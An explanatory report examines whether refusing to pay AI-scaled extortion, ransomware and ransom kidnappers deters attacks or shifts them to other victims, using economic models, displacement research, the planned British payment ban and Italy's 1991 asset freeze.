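# Refusing to pay AI-scaled extortion: whether it deters attackers or shifts them to other targets

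## Extortion, refusal to pay, and what deterrence and displacement would look like

Extortion is the demand for money or another benefit under threat of harm if the victim refuses. Examples include kidnapping for ransom, blackmail over private images, and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays for the key. The standard advice to victims is to refuse. This advice is based on the prediction that criminals who earn nothing will give up, but they may instead move on to someone who pays.

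Human labour used to limit how many people one criminal could threaten. In AI-scaled extortion, AI does part of that labour, such as writing messages, choosing targets, negotiating, or making synthetic compromising material (images, video, audio or documents that appear to show a real person doing something damaging). Criminals can now threaten to publish fake intimate pictures of people who have never sent a real one.

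Refusal is hard to judge because the victim bears all of the threatened harm, while any benefit goes mostly to strangers. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), which models how criminals set their prices, treats each refusal as a positive externality, meaning a benefit to people who had no part in the decision. In the model, when fewer victims pay, the criminals' most profitable ransom is lower, and so is their profit. Debabrata Dey and Atanu Lahiri, in *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* (2025), model the effects of paying. In their multi-period game, each breached firm chooses whether to pay, and every payment raises the chance of a later attack on that firm and on the others. Dey told the University of Kansas, in *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), that a firm that pays resembles a paper factory whose effluent harms fishermen downstream,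 though paying is "often the easiest way out" for the firm itself.

Both arguments depend on criminals attacking less when they earn less. If they instead choose their victims more carefully, refusing to pay protects the refuser but shifts the harm to whoever they target next.

### The parts of an extortion attempt

An extorter chooses a target, obtains or creates leverage, makes a threat, demands payment, collects it, and promises not to carry out the threat. Refusal stops the payment, but it deters extorters only if it affects their choice of the next target, which they often make without knowing how that target will respond.

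Ransomware gangs have leverage because victims need their systems. After an attack in 2024 on Synnovis, a pathology company part-owned by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two London hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025). The criminals offer a decryption key in return for payment, and the victim soon finds out whether it works, so they have a reason to keep their promise. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* points out that victims will pay more if they expect to get their files back, so a profit-seeking gang should return them unless doing so is very expensive.

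In data-theft extortion, attackers threaten to leak files they have copied, so they don't need to lock the victim's machines. In March 2024, a ransomware group posted three terabytes of patient data stolen from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish health board. The Home Office distinguishes paying for a decryption key from paying to suppress a leak. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay, because a victim who pays to suppress a leak cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy.

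Sextortion is extortion that uses sexual images. If the image is real, the extorter must first obtain it. *Sexually Coerced Extortion*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), describes offenders who manipulate teenagers into intimate exchanges online, sometimes record them without their knowledge, and then demand money or gift cards, threatening to send the images to family, friends or school. An extorter who uses a fake image can skip the manipulation. They copy an ordinary portrait from a staff page or social media account, use software to make it sexual, and send it to the person pictured with the same demand. A promise to delete the fake image offers little protection, since the same software can make another in minutes.

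Every kind of extortion has a break-even payment rate, the share of victims who must pay for an average attempt to cover its cost. This rate is higher for kidnapping than for automated threats, because a gang must guard, feed and hide its captive for as long as the bargaining lasts, and it can sell the release only once. Refusal to pay can therefore make kidnapping unprofitable far more easily than it can automated threats.

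### Forms of refusal

A private person who ignores a blackmail message decides after the threat arrives, and the extorter learns only that one victim did not pay. An organisation can adopt a policy of refusal in advance, but its directors can drop it during an attack. A government's no-concessions policy is a public declaration that it will not pay or bargain. A rule already bars British government departments from using taxpayers' money for ransoms. In 2023, 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group of governments, joined eight insurance bodies in a non-binding statement that "relevant institutions" under those governments would not make ransomware payments.

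A payment ban legally removes the victim's choice to pay. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), announced plans to forbid ransomware payments by public bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure, which would still need legislation. Insurance that excludes ransoms leaves the victim free to pay but makes it find the money itself, so the exclusion constrains a small firm much more than a rich one.

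These forms differ in how firmly they bind the victim and how much of the refusal an extorter can see beforehand. Even a ban does not bind victims completely. The Home Office accepted that they might look for other ways to pay, though it expected most reputable cryptocurrency brokers to turn them away. Visibility matters at least as much as firmness, and the best evidence on it comes from car theft.

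### Telling deterrence from displacement

Deterrence reduces the total number of attempts because extorters expect less gain or more punishment. Displacement moves attempts elsewhere without an equal fall in the total. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five directions in which crime can move: to another time, place, target, method or type of offence. Displacement is benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old, and malign if they do more. The guide also describes the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which protecting some targets also reduces crime against others.

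Two studies of LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can trace it after a theft, show how the same precaution can deter theft or shift it to other cars. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had LoJack. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and fell less in the rest of the state. Only around 2% of cars had the device, so nearly all the benefit went to owners who had not bought it. In Mexico, Ford installed it in certain new models in certain states and advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by about 55%, but that a rise in thefts of unequipped cars in neighbouring states offset most of that reduction. The rise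 was largest for the same models, and thefts in distant states did not change significantly.

By analogy with LoJack, extorters who can tell in advance that a victim will refuse to pay should move on to other victims, while hidden refusal lowers their expected return from everybody. But LoJack also got thieves arrested and exposed the workshops that bought from them, whereas a refusal only wastes some of the extorter's effort. Hidden refusal by 2% of victims would surely do much less than hidden transmitters in 2% of cars.

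The British plan has this problem. The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but will not publish a full list. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reported that a spokesperson gave no answer to the question of why criminals would hold back if they don't know whom the ban covers. The Home Office had earlier rated the risk of attacks shifting to the wider economy as low because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. That reasoning undercuts part of the case for the ban, since attackers who do not choose victims by sector will not avoid hospitals. The remaining hope is that lower total income shrinks the ransomware trade.

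Suppose a country bans its hospitals from paying ransoms, and ransomware attacks on them fall. The table shows what else the records should contain if the ban deterred attackers, and what they should contain if it shifted them to other targets.

| Explanation | Ransomware attacks on the hospitals | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fall | No matching rise in other victims, countries, methods or crimes |
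| Displacement to other victims | Fall | Attacks rise on organisations that may still pay, such as private firms |
| Displacement to other places | Fall | Attacks rise on hospitals in countries without a ban |
| Displacement to another method | Fall | Threats to publish stolen patient files rise, with no systems locked |
| Displacement to another crime | Fall | The same groups turn to fraud or to selling stolen data |
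| Diffusion of benefits | Fall | Attacks also fall on similar organisations outside the ban |
| A general decline, unrelated to the ban | Fall | Attacks fall everywhere, including where the ban could have no influence |

The middle column is the same in every row, so a before-and-after count of attacks on the protected group can't distinguish deterrence from displacement. Displacement in time would look different, perhaps with a rush of attacks just before the ban takes effect.

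The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *Assessing Displacement*, recommends measuring three groups before and after any intervention: the protected group, those to which crime might plausibly move, and a control group that the intervention cannot affect. In its worked example, crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 150 in one neighbouring area, and fall from 75 to 50 in another. The intervention therefore prevents 75 crimes overall, not the 100 suggested by the protected area alone. A control group is very hard to find for extortion because ransomware crews work across borders and can reach almost any organisation with a network connection, so a payment ban in one country could affect the supposed control as well. Displacement may also emerge only gradually, which makes it harder to measure.

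### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have tested for displacement many times, mostly after changes such as better locks, lighting or street layouts. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations and concluded that displacement is the exception and is usually smaller than the drop in crime. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that across their 572 checks, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's intended reach, in 27%. Displacement to other targets appeared in 33% of the checks that looked for it, and displacement to other methods in 22%.

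These figures are a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns in *Appendix A* that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Nearly half the checks also concerned offenders moving from one place to another. Distance and unfamiliar streets discourage such moves, but they don't hinder online extorters.

Extorters also resemble the offenders who switch targets or methods. People who commit crimes for money are more likely than others to look for a new target with a similar return, and career criminals are more likely than casual ones to learn a new method. *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in Bogotá in which more intensive policing and city services moved crime, especially property crime, to nearby areas. The results ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, although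 homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city. The paper suggests that a visible state presence may deter crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation, and extortion is a highly calculated crime.

According to the policing guide, displacement often fails to occur because offenders know only certain techniques, need time to find new targets, and have limited hours to offend. AI eases all three constraints, at least for crimes that consist mainly of writing and making images. The 26% average is therefore probably too low as a starting estimate for AI-scaled extortion, though no study in that review tested anything like it.

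### What the records miss

Victims often hide both the attack and the payment. The Home Office's proposals aimed partly to reduce payments, but the department admitted that under-reporting and the lack of a true baseline might make a reduction impossible to measure. It estimated that between 11% and 33% of victims pay. The lower figure came from Trend Micro, a security company. The upper one was a National Crime Agency estimate of how many British victims engaged with the criminals, which does not necessarily mean paying them. Partly using that range, the department estimated that a universal duty to report would produce between 858 and 13,002 private-sector reports a year.

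Official counts of attacks also fluctuate. Britain's data protection regulator received 173 reports of ransomware in the first quarter of 2023, 511 in the second and 211 in the third, so whether a policy appears to work could depend on the starting quarter. The British plan would also require medium and large organisations to report attacks within 72 hours, so recorded attacks could rise just as the ban takes effect, even if the true number were falling. Sextortion figures have a similar weakness. The IWF acted on 397 reports in 2025, 127% more than in 2024, but nearly all such reports in recent years came from children using a dedicated reporting service, and some of the growth may be because more children had heard of it.

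Ransomware groups run leak sites, where they name victims and post stolen files. The number of British victims on these sites has doubled since 2022. Victims pay partly to stay off the list, so more names can mean either more attacks or more refusals to pay, and a successful campaign against paying could make the lists longer for a while. The groups also have a motive to exaggerate, since a long list frightens future victims.

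Much of the other evidence comes from companies that negotiate with attackers or restore systems. They see demands and payments that few others see, but only among clients who called for help. They also sell services to people who fear attack. Their client base can change unnoticed. If more organisations learn to recover from backups on their own, the remaining clients will be those in the worst trouble, and the payment rate among a company's clients could rise while the rate among all victims falls.

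## What economic models predict when victims refuse and threats become cheap

The available records are patchy enough to fit more than one explanation. Economic models can at least show how refusal should affect attacks and payments, and what must be true of extorters for the prediction to hold. Most of these models treat an extorter as a business that weighs income against costs.

### When an attempt pays

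An attempt is worth making if the payment rate times the average payment exceeds the cost of the attempt plus the expected punishment. Expected punishment is the chance that the police catch the extorter multiplied by what the extorter would then lose. With p for the payment rate, P for the average payment, c for the cost and s for the expected punishment, an attempt pays when

p × P > c + s

Dividing both sides by P gives the break-even payment rate:

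(c + s) / P

Suppose an extorter runs no risk of arrest and collects $800 from each victim who pays. If each attempt costs $40, perhaps because a person has to correspond with the victim, the extorter breaks even when 5% of victims pay. If software does the same work for $0.40, the break-even rate is 0.05%, or one victim in 2,000.

If a public campaign persuades more people to refuse and the payment rate drops from 10% to 4%, average income per attempt drops from $80 to $32. The extorter with $40 costs, who used to make a profit of $40 per attempt, now loses $8 and should stop. The extorter with $0.40 costs still makes $31.60 per attempt and has no reason to send fewer messages. To stop that extorter, the campaign would have to cut the payment rate from 10% to 0.05%.

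Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, applied the same condition to published figures. The estimated cost of an attack was $4,200, including $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to hacked machines in the United States and $800 for a program that installs the ransomware on them. Average payments ranged from $170,404 to $312,493, depending on the survey, and only 54% of attacks encrypted any data. With those figures, attackers break even if between 2.5% and 4.6% of the organisations whose files they lock agree to pay. Galinkin also calculated that halving the payment rate from 56% to 28% would leave a profit of roughly $21,600 to $43,000 per attack, and compared this with a software engineer's pay in Europe, although that pay is for a full year and a crew can run many attacks in that time.

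The $4,200 leaves out labour and the risk of arrest. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) describes attackers who spend days or weeks working through a large organisation's network until they can reach its backups. If that work cost $20,000 per attack, which is a guess, the break-even payment rate on Galinkin's other figures would be between 14% and 26%. The Home Office thinks that 11–33% of victims pay. Refusal might therefore already be close to making some targeted attacks unprofitable, or nowhere near it, depending on a labour cost that outsiders can't see.

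### Where the size of the ransom comes from

The break-even formula takes the average payment as given, but the economist Reinhard Selten derived the payment in a 1976 model of kidnapping. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out and extends his model. The kidnapper seizes a hostage and demands a ransom, and the family makes an offer. If the offer is below the demand, the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger, with probability a × (1 − offer/demand), where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how dangerous the kidnapper is. Otherwise the kidnapper decides rationally whether to take the money and release the hostage. At the end, the police catch the kidnapper with probability q.

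Selten solved the game backwards from its last decision. A cool kidnapper gains nothing by killing and so would accept any offer, which means that a family facing a perfectly rational kidnapper would offer next to nothing. All of the kidnapper's bargaining power comes from a. If the family values the hostage's life at W, the best demand is

a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q)

and the family pays it in full. Kidnapping is profitable only if a × W/(1 + a) exceeds q × X, where X is the punishment. With a at 0.5, W at $300,000 and a 20% chance of capture, the kidnapper demands $125,000, and only a punishment that the kidnapper rates as worse than losing $500,000 would prevent the crime. The model sets the cost of preparing a kidnapping at zero, so punishment does all the deterring.

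In Selten's game nobody refuses, because the kidnapper knows exactly how much the family will pay. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies the game to ransomware, with a criminal who is unsure how much the victim values the files. The criminal must choose between a low demand that everyone will meet and a high one that only some will. If 30% of victims would pay up to $1 million and the rest up to $100,000, demanding $1 million earns about three times as much as demanding $100,000, even though 70% of victims refuse. A low payment rate can therefore result from high demands rather than stronger resistance, and criminals' revenue may be rising.

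### The collective problem

Dey and Lahiri's *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021) works out when firms would pay even though they would all be better off if none did. It uses an earlier, two-firm version of their 2025 game, in which a breached firm that refuses to pay loses more than the ransom.

To see the trap, take a ransom of $100,000 and a loss of $140,000 from refusing. Let the risk of a breach be 10% if neither firm paid in the previous period, 30% if one did and 50% if both did, and let a dollar next period be worth 90 cents today. Their formulas then give each firm's expected cost over all future periods:

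| | Other firm refuses | Other firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm refuses** | $126,000 | $153,700 |
| **This firm pays** | $109,800 | $140,600 |

Paying is cheaper for each firm whatever the other does, so both pay and bear costs of $140,600 each. If both refused, each would bear $126,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a payment ban gets both firms out of it.

With these risks, the ban lowers the two firms' combined cost only if refusing costs between 22% and 56% more than paying. Below 22%, both firms refuse without any law. Above 56%, the ban makes both worse off, because paying is cheaper even after counting the extra attacks. Between 22% and 28%, only one firm would pay without a ban, and the ban harms that firm even though it lowers the combined cost.

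The width of this band depends on how much a payment encourages attackers, and the values above are only illustrative. If each payment raised the next period's risk from 10% to 12% instead of 30%, a ban would help only where refusing cost between about 1.8% and 3.7% more than paying. But the collective problem is worse with more than two firms. Dey and Lahiri give formulas for any number of firms in the *Online Supplement* to their 2025 paper. If the same total effect is spread across 1,000 firms, so that payments by all of them together still raise the risk from 10% to 50%, every firm will pay as soon as refusing costs 0.06% more than paying, because its own payment barely changes its own risk. As a group, they would gain from refusing even if it cost up to 56% more.

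Private people who receive threats are in the same position as the 1,000 firms, or a worse one. A government facing kidnappers is better placed because, as Cartwright and colleagues point out, the same government bargains every time and so benefits later from refusing today.

### The commitment problem

A government may fail to refuse even when it would gain from refusing. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to study when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. Such a vow may deter kidnappers before an attack, but once they hold someone, keeping it may get the hostage killed. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) describes the vow as time-inconsistent, meaning that a government may make it sincerely and later want to break it if the kidnappers take someone important enough. Kidnappers who foresee this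 will ignore the vow and look for valuable hostages. Fanatical groups may attack even if they believe the vow, because they want publicity or martyrdom.

An ordinary ransomware victim's vow to refuse is even weaker. The firm in the example above can announce that it never pays, but after a breach it must choose between losing $140,000 by refusing and $100,000 by paying. Cartwright and colleagues call such a victim's threat to refuse "non-credible". The threat becomes believable if something changes those losses, such as a legal penalty for paying or backups that make the loss from refusing smaller than the ransom.

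A community can also limit what its members pay. *The Ransom Cap* (Dewan, 2026) models a rule from the Mishnah, the early code of Jewish law, that forbids redeeming captives for more than their value. The rule restrains a father who would pay anything for his son, because high ransoms invite more captures. In the model, a cap works better than a ban when captors can sell their captives. A ransom equal to the slave-market price brings the captive home and earns the captor no more than a sale would. If captors have no other buyer, they gain from any ransom, so total refusal is best.

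Dewan's reasoning supports refusing outright to pay over a faked intimate picture, which has almost no resale value because anyone who wanted one could make it. The reasoning doesn't apply well to stolen files, because a data thief can take the ransom and still sell a copy, whereas a slave-trader who accepts a ransom no longer has the captive.

### A ban that covers only some victims

Imagine a ransomware crew with time for 100 attacks a year, which it divides between hospitals and private firms. The first attack on either group earns $50,000 after costs, and each further attack on that group earns $200 less, because the crew goes for the easiest victims first. The crew can also spend its time on other work, whether fraud or an honest job. Then a ban stops nearly all hospitals from paying, and attacking them loses money. What happens next depends on how well the other work pays:

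| Other work pays, per attack given up | Attacks before the ban (hospitals / firms) | Attacks after the ban (hospitals / firms) | Change in total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 100 | None |
| $35,000 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 75 | Down 25 |
| $45,000 | 25 / 25 | 0 / 25 | Down 25 |

If other work pays $25,000, the crew moves every attack to private firms, and the ban only changes who is attacked. At $35,000, the crew makes 25 more attacks on firms and then stops, because the next one would earn no more than the other work. If that other work is fraud, some of the apparent deterrence is a shift to another crime. At $45,000, the crew already spent half its time on other work before the ban. A 26th attack on a firm wasn't worth making then and still isn't, so the ban doesn't change the number of attacks on firms.

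A partial ban on paying shifts attacks to victims it doesn't cover if the crew was already spending all its time on extortion. Total attacks fall only if further attacks on those victims would earn the crew no more than other work.

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) found a similar shift in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, which models two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities. When one group stands to lose more from an attack and will therefore pay more, the attacker turns away from the other group, making it safer. They expect the effect to be strong if attackers focus their efforts, for example by writing deceptive emails to chosen people.

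Dey and Lahiri suggest exempting firms from a partial ban if refusing to pay would cause them very large losses, since a ban hurts them most. In Dewan's model, however, letting rich captives buy their freedom at any price raises the reward for seizing them, so captors target the rich. By that reasoning, exempting hospitals would make them the most attractive targets. The models differ because Dey and Lahiri's basic model assumes that a payment raises the risk for every firm equally, whereas Dewan's captors choose victims by how much they expect to collect. The British plan, which covers hospitals, makes sense if attackers choose victims as Dewan's captors do. If they attack at random, it removes the option of paying from some of the organisations that need it most.

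### When attempts cost almost nothing

The crew moved from hospitals to firms because it could make only 100 attacks. If software makes attempts almost free, that limit no longer applies, and the crew will have threatened every firm worth threatening before the ban begins. The ban then frees no effort for attacking firms, so it should shift few attacks to other victims.

Refusers lose their protection when threats become cheap. An extorter who spends weeks on each victim has good reason to avoid people who won't pay, but one who spends 40 cents has no reason to find out who they are. Checking whether an organisation falls under a ban might cost more than threatening it, so extorters may never see even a public and binding refusal.

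Cartwright and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about security spending, in a game adapted from Lapan and Sandler's. A victim who would pay can deter an attacker only by making a large enough share of attacks fail. That share is the ransom divided by the sum of the ransom and the attacker's cost of a failed attack. With an $800 ransom, a victim must stop 95.2% of attacks if each failure costs the attacker $40, and 99.95% if it costs 40 cents. They judged such strong defence unlikely, and concluded that everyone faces the threat as long as some victims are willing to pay.

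Cheaper attempts can also lower the payment rate without making anyone more willing to refuse. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $800 with a probability of 10%, and 100,000 others would do so with a probability of 1%. When an attempt costs $40, extorters threaten only the first group, and about 100 people pay. When it costs 40 cents, they threaten everybody, and about 1,100 people pay. The payment rate falls from 10% to about 1.1%, which would look as if the advice to refuse were working, but the extorters' income rises elevenfold.

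Refusal still reduces extorters' total earnings, which can matter if they have fixed costs to recover. Laszka and colleagues include the cost of developing the ransomware in their model. If a campaign costs $50,000 to build and refusals cut its income to $30,000, nobody will build it, however cheap each message is. But fixed costs are falling as well. A 2017 study that Galinkin cites found ransomware on sale for a median price of $10.50.

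### The costs that remain

Besides writing messages and making images, extorters must talk to victims, collect the money, hide where it came from and stay out of prison. Whether refusal can deter AI-scaled extortion depends largely on how this other work and the risk of prison grow with the number of victims.

Ryan and colleagues explain that early ransomware demanded small, fixed sums from large numbers of people because bargaining with each of them wasn't worth the effort. Attackers bargain with large organisations because so much money is at stake, and they study the victim's accounts to estimate what it can pay. AI that reads documents and writes replies could make both tasks cheap enough to use on small victims. That would raise the average payment and cut the cost, and both changes lower the break-even rate.

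Attackers bear the cost of collecting money only when a victim pays. August, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency on Cybersecurity*, write that cryptocurrencies moved criminals from older kinds of attack towards ransomware. Making payments harder to collect might reverse that shift, though Galinkin notes that extorters could switch to gift cards.

In the $800 example, suppose laundering takes 30% of each payment and dealing with each victim who pays takes $60 of labour. The extorter keeps $500, and the break-even rate for a 40-cent attempt rises from 0.05% to only 0.08%. Conversations raise it more, because extorters also have them with people who never pay. If one target in five replies and each exchange takes $5 of labour, every attempt costs a dollar more and the break-even rate becomes 0.28%.

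These limits may bring displacement back at the negotiation stage. An extorter with plenty of messages but few negotiators will threaten everybody, then have the negotiators focus on those who reply and seem likely to pay. A person who refuses at once frees the negotiators to pursue somebody else.

The risk of arrest could be the largest remaining cost, depending on how it grows with the number of attempts. If an extorter would give $1 million to avoid prison and a campaign of any size carries a 1% chance of arrest, the expected punishment is equivalent to $10,000. Spread over 100 attempts, that is $100 each, and an extorter who keeps $500 from each payer would need about a fifth of victims to pay to break even. Spread over 100,000 attempts, it is a negligible 10 cents each. If each new victim instead adds a 1 in 200,000 chance of arrest, because any of them might go to the police, punishment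 costs $5 per attempt at any scale and the break-even rate is about 1%. Reporting a threat may therefore do more to deter cheap extortion than silently refusing to pay.

### Backups, promises and taxes

Most of the ransomware models support better recovery, because it reduces what victims lose by refusing to pay. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, an organisation pays only if the ransom is no larger than the value of the data it would lose, and frequent backups reduce that value. In their calculations for 100 identical organisations, everyone made backups and the attacker quit if backups were cheap enough. At moderate prices, the organisations would have done best if they had all backed up heavily and driven the attacker off, but each one spent less on backups and the attacks continued.

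In the same simulations, no feasible level of backup drove the attacker away when attacks were cheap, even if the organisations coordinated, though they could still reduce their losses. When attacks were moderately expensive, coordination did drive the attacker away, and when they were very expensive, the attacker left without it. The result also assumes a single attacker and threats that depend on locked data. Backups don't help against extortion that uses stolen data or fake pictures. Galinkin also recommends off-site backups, with government incentives to adopt them, on the assumption that attackers keep demanding the same sums.

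Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, are less sure about backups, finding that their value depends on their cost, and less sure that criminals keep their promises. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) and Cartwright and colleagues also argue that profit-seeking gangs should return files, but in their models victims judge the attacker correctly. In Fang and colleagues' game, victims can't tell an attacker who returns files from one who never does, and attackers who never return them can earn high profits.

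Attackers who take a ransom and break their promises benefit from the reputation that more reliable gangs have built, and they damage it. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) studies a related trick, in which attackers signal that they have stolen data to raise the ransom, and the victim can't be sure whether they have. If AI brings in many newcomers with no reputation to protect, more victims should conclude that paying gets them nothing. Payment rates might then fall without a ban on paying or a campaign against it.

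Governments could also change the cost of paying. In 2021 Dey and Lahiri thought a complete ban excessive and suggested taxing ransoms and giving aid to firms that refuse. Their 2025 paper, *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, concludes that this works only if attackers don't adapt. If they do, prohibition may be the only remedy. For example, if refusing costs a firm $140,000, a 50% tax on a $100,000 ransom makes paying cost $150,000, so the firm refuses. But if the attacker cuts the demand to $90,000, paying costs $135,000 with the tax, and the firm pays. The tax reduces what the attacker earns but doesn't stop the payment. If firms obey a ban, the attacker can't get around it by lowering the demand. In their earlier paper, however, Dey and Lahiri doubted that firms would obey, since a desperate firm can split a payment into smaller sums and send them through several accounts.

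All of these results assume that people make calculated decisions. In Chen, Wang and Lan's *Coping with Digital Extortion*, a laboratory study of security spending and refusal to pay, participants' decisions departed from the theory. Professional extorters probably follow it more closely than frightened victims do.

### Predictions that data can check

| Assumption | What the data should then show | What would contradict it |
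|---|---|---|
| Attackers have limited time and choose victims by likely payment | After a partial ban, attacks rise on organisations that may still pay | Attacks on those organisations stay level while attacks on covered ones fall |
| Attempts cost almost nothing | Groups known to refuse receive as many threats as anyone else | Threats against those groups fall |
| Cheaper attempts reach people who are less likely to pay | The payment rate falls while the number of payers rises | The payment rate and the number of payers fall together |
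| Extorters raise demands to suit the victims who will pay most | Average payments rise as the payment rate falls | Average payments fall along with the payment rate |
| Backups weaken only threats that depend on locked files | Attackers turn to data theft as victims get better at recovery | Data-theft extortion doesn't grow as recovery improves |
| Payments encourage later attacks | Attacks fall some time after total payments fall | Attacks keep rising for years after total payments fall |

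## Kidnapping for ransom: countries that banned or refused payment

Governments were refusing to pay kidnappers long before ransomware existed, and a few have also tried to stop families from paying. Refusal ought to work better against kidnapping than against automated threats, because holding a captive is costly and risky. Kidnapping is also hard to hide. Barbieri and Mete (2021) write in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of abductions by the Calabrian mafia, that families reported almost all of them. But when an extorter threatens to publish a fake picture, the victim may be the only other person who knows about it.

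Kidnapping and AI-scaled extortion involve much the same bargaining, and either kind of extorter may take the money and break the promise. But a count of kidnappings doesn't show every effect of refusing to pay. Gangs may hold hostages longer or kill them, and families may keep paying without telling the police.

### Italy's freeze on family assets

Barbieri and Mete counted 688 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1968 and 2012, including 511 between 1974 and 1984, an average of 46 a year in that period. Calabrian gangs probably committed about two-thirds of the kidnappings whose perpetrators could be classified. They often seized people in the rich north and hid them in the mountains of Calabria, more than a thousand kilometres away.

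In January 1991 Italy's government issued an emergency decree, which parliament made permanent in March. Under *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991), as published by Italy's highest court, the Corte Suprema di Cassazione, a judge must freeze the property of the hostage, the hostage's spouse and any relatives who live with them. The judge may also freeze other people's property if it seems likely to be used for the ransom. Go-betweens who help to deliver a ransom commit a crime, and anyone who knows about a kidnapping and doesn't report it can go to prison for up to three years. The law also voids kidnap insurance. It exempts people who pay or keep silent for the sake of a close relative, so a family that finds money despite the freeze isn't punished for paying. Prosecutors can ask a judge to release funds for a controlled payment if that would help to identify or catch the kidnappers.

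Kidnappings became rare, but most of the fall came before the 1991 law. In *What is Old is New Again*, written for the security company Recorded Future, Lesmes and Liska (2024) read the yearly numbers off Barbieri and Mete's graph. Kidnappings peaked at 73 in 1977 and were below 10 in 1990. There were 12 in 1991, and the number dipped in 1992, rose again in 1993 and tapered off after 1994.

Some magistrates were already freezing families' assets before 1991. In *Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione*, a bill to amend the law, Senator Fumagalli Carulli (1996) explained that the 1991 decree made compulsory what had been left to each magistrate's judgement. If those earlier freezes deterred any kidnappers, comparing the years before and after 1991 would understate the effect of freezing assets.

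Lesmes and Liska cite Barbieri and Mete as evidence that the ban influenced the gangs' decisions. But Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation for the decline in kidnappings, because much else was changing. A small number of Calabrian families had come to run the kidnapping business, which made them easier to investigate. Parliament took away prison privileges from kidnappers who would not cooperate. At Luino, in the north, officers killed all four members of a gang before a planned abduction. Television coverage had also made each case a political embarrassment, especially after the mother of one hostage, Cesare Casella, appeared in chains in a Calabrian town square. The cocaine trade offered gangs more money for less risk, so part of the decline may have been a shift to another crime, though Barbieri and Mete think this explains only a limited share.

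Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that families went on paying ransoms after 1991. They found more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, perhaps because the state had become less able to hide its own secret contributions. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, they collected five billion lire, half of what they had demanded, despite the freeze. In September 1998 a speaker in Italy's lower house accused the state of bargaining secretly in that case and two others while it imposed the freeze on families. Barbieri and Mete doubt that records of such deals will ever come to light, so the accusation is hard to test.

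Paying didn't always free the hostage. Casella's family paid a billion lire, about €1 million in 2021 money, seven months after his abduction in January 1988. The kidnappers called it a first instalment and asked for two billion more. He escaped after 743 days, weeks after police had wounded and captured one of the gang at a staged handover.

The law may also have changed how kidnappers worked. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) covers 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the hostage survived. After 1991 the cases split into "express" kidnappings, which lasted four days or fewer, and very long ones, which averaged about 200 days. The freeze could explain both, because some families pay within days, before a judge can freeze their assets, while those who miss that chance have to raise the money quietly through friends,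 which takes time.

However, only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. The regression linking the law to express kidnappings marks the result as highly significant but puts the law's effect on their probability at practically zero. The split in the raw durations is better evidence. It may even understate the change, since the data include only reported kidnappings, and a family that pays within a day or two may never call the police.

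Fumagalli Carulli thought the freeze made kidnappers harder to catch. Kidnappers had often made mistakes while negotiating the price that led to their arrest, but the law cut off that contact and encouraged families to keep quiet. Her bill would have let families pay as long as they told the police, and frozen the assets only of people who hid what they knew.

### Colombia and Nigeria

Colombia banned ransom payments in 1993, as kidnappings by the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, were approaching their peak. According to Lesmes and Liska, a high court soon struck the ban down because it intruded on families' right to privacy. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research institute RAND, Jenkins (2018) concluded that the Italian and Colombian bans had "little apparent effect", but the Colombian ban was in force too briefly to have much.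 Kidnappers took more than 2,000 people in some years, and investigators working under the later peace process identified 21,000 victims between 1993 and 2012.

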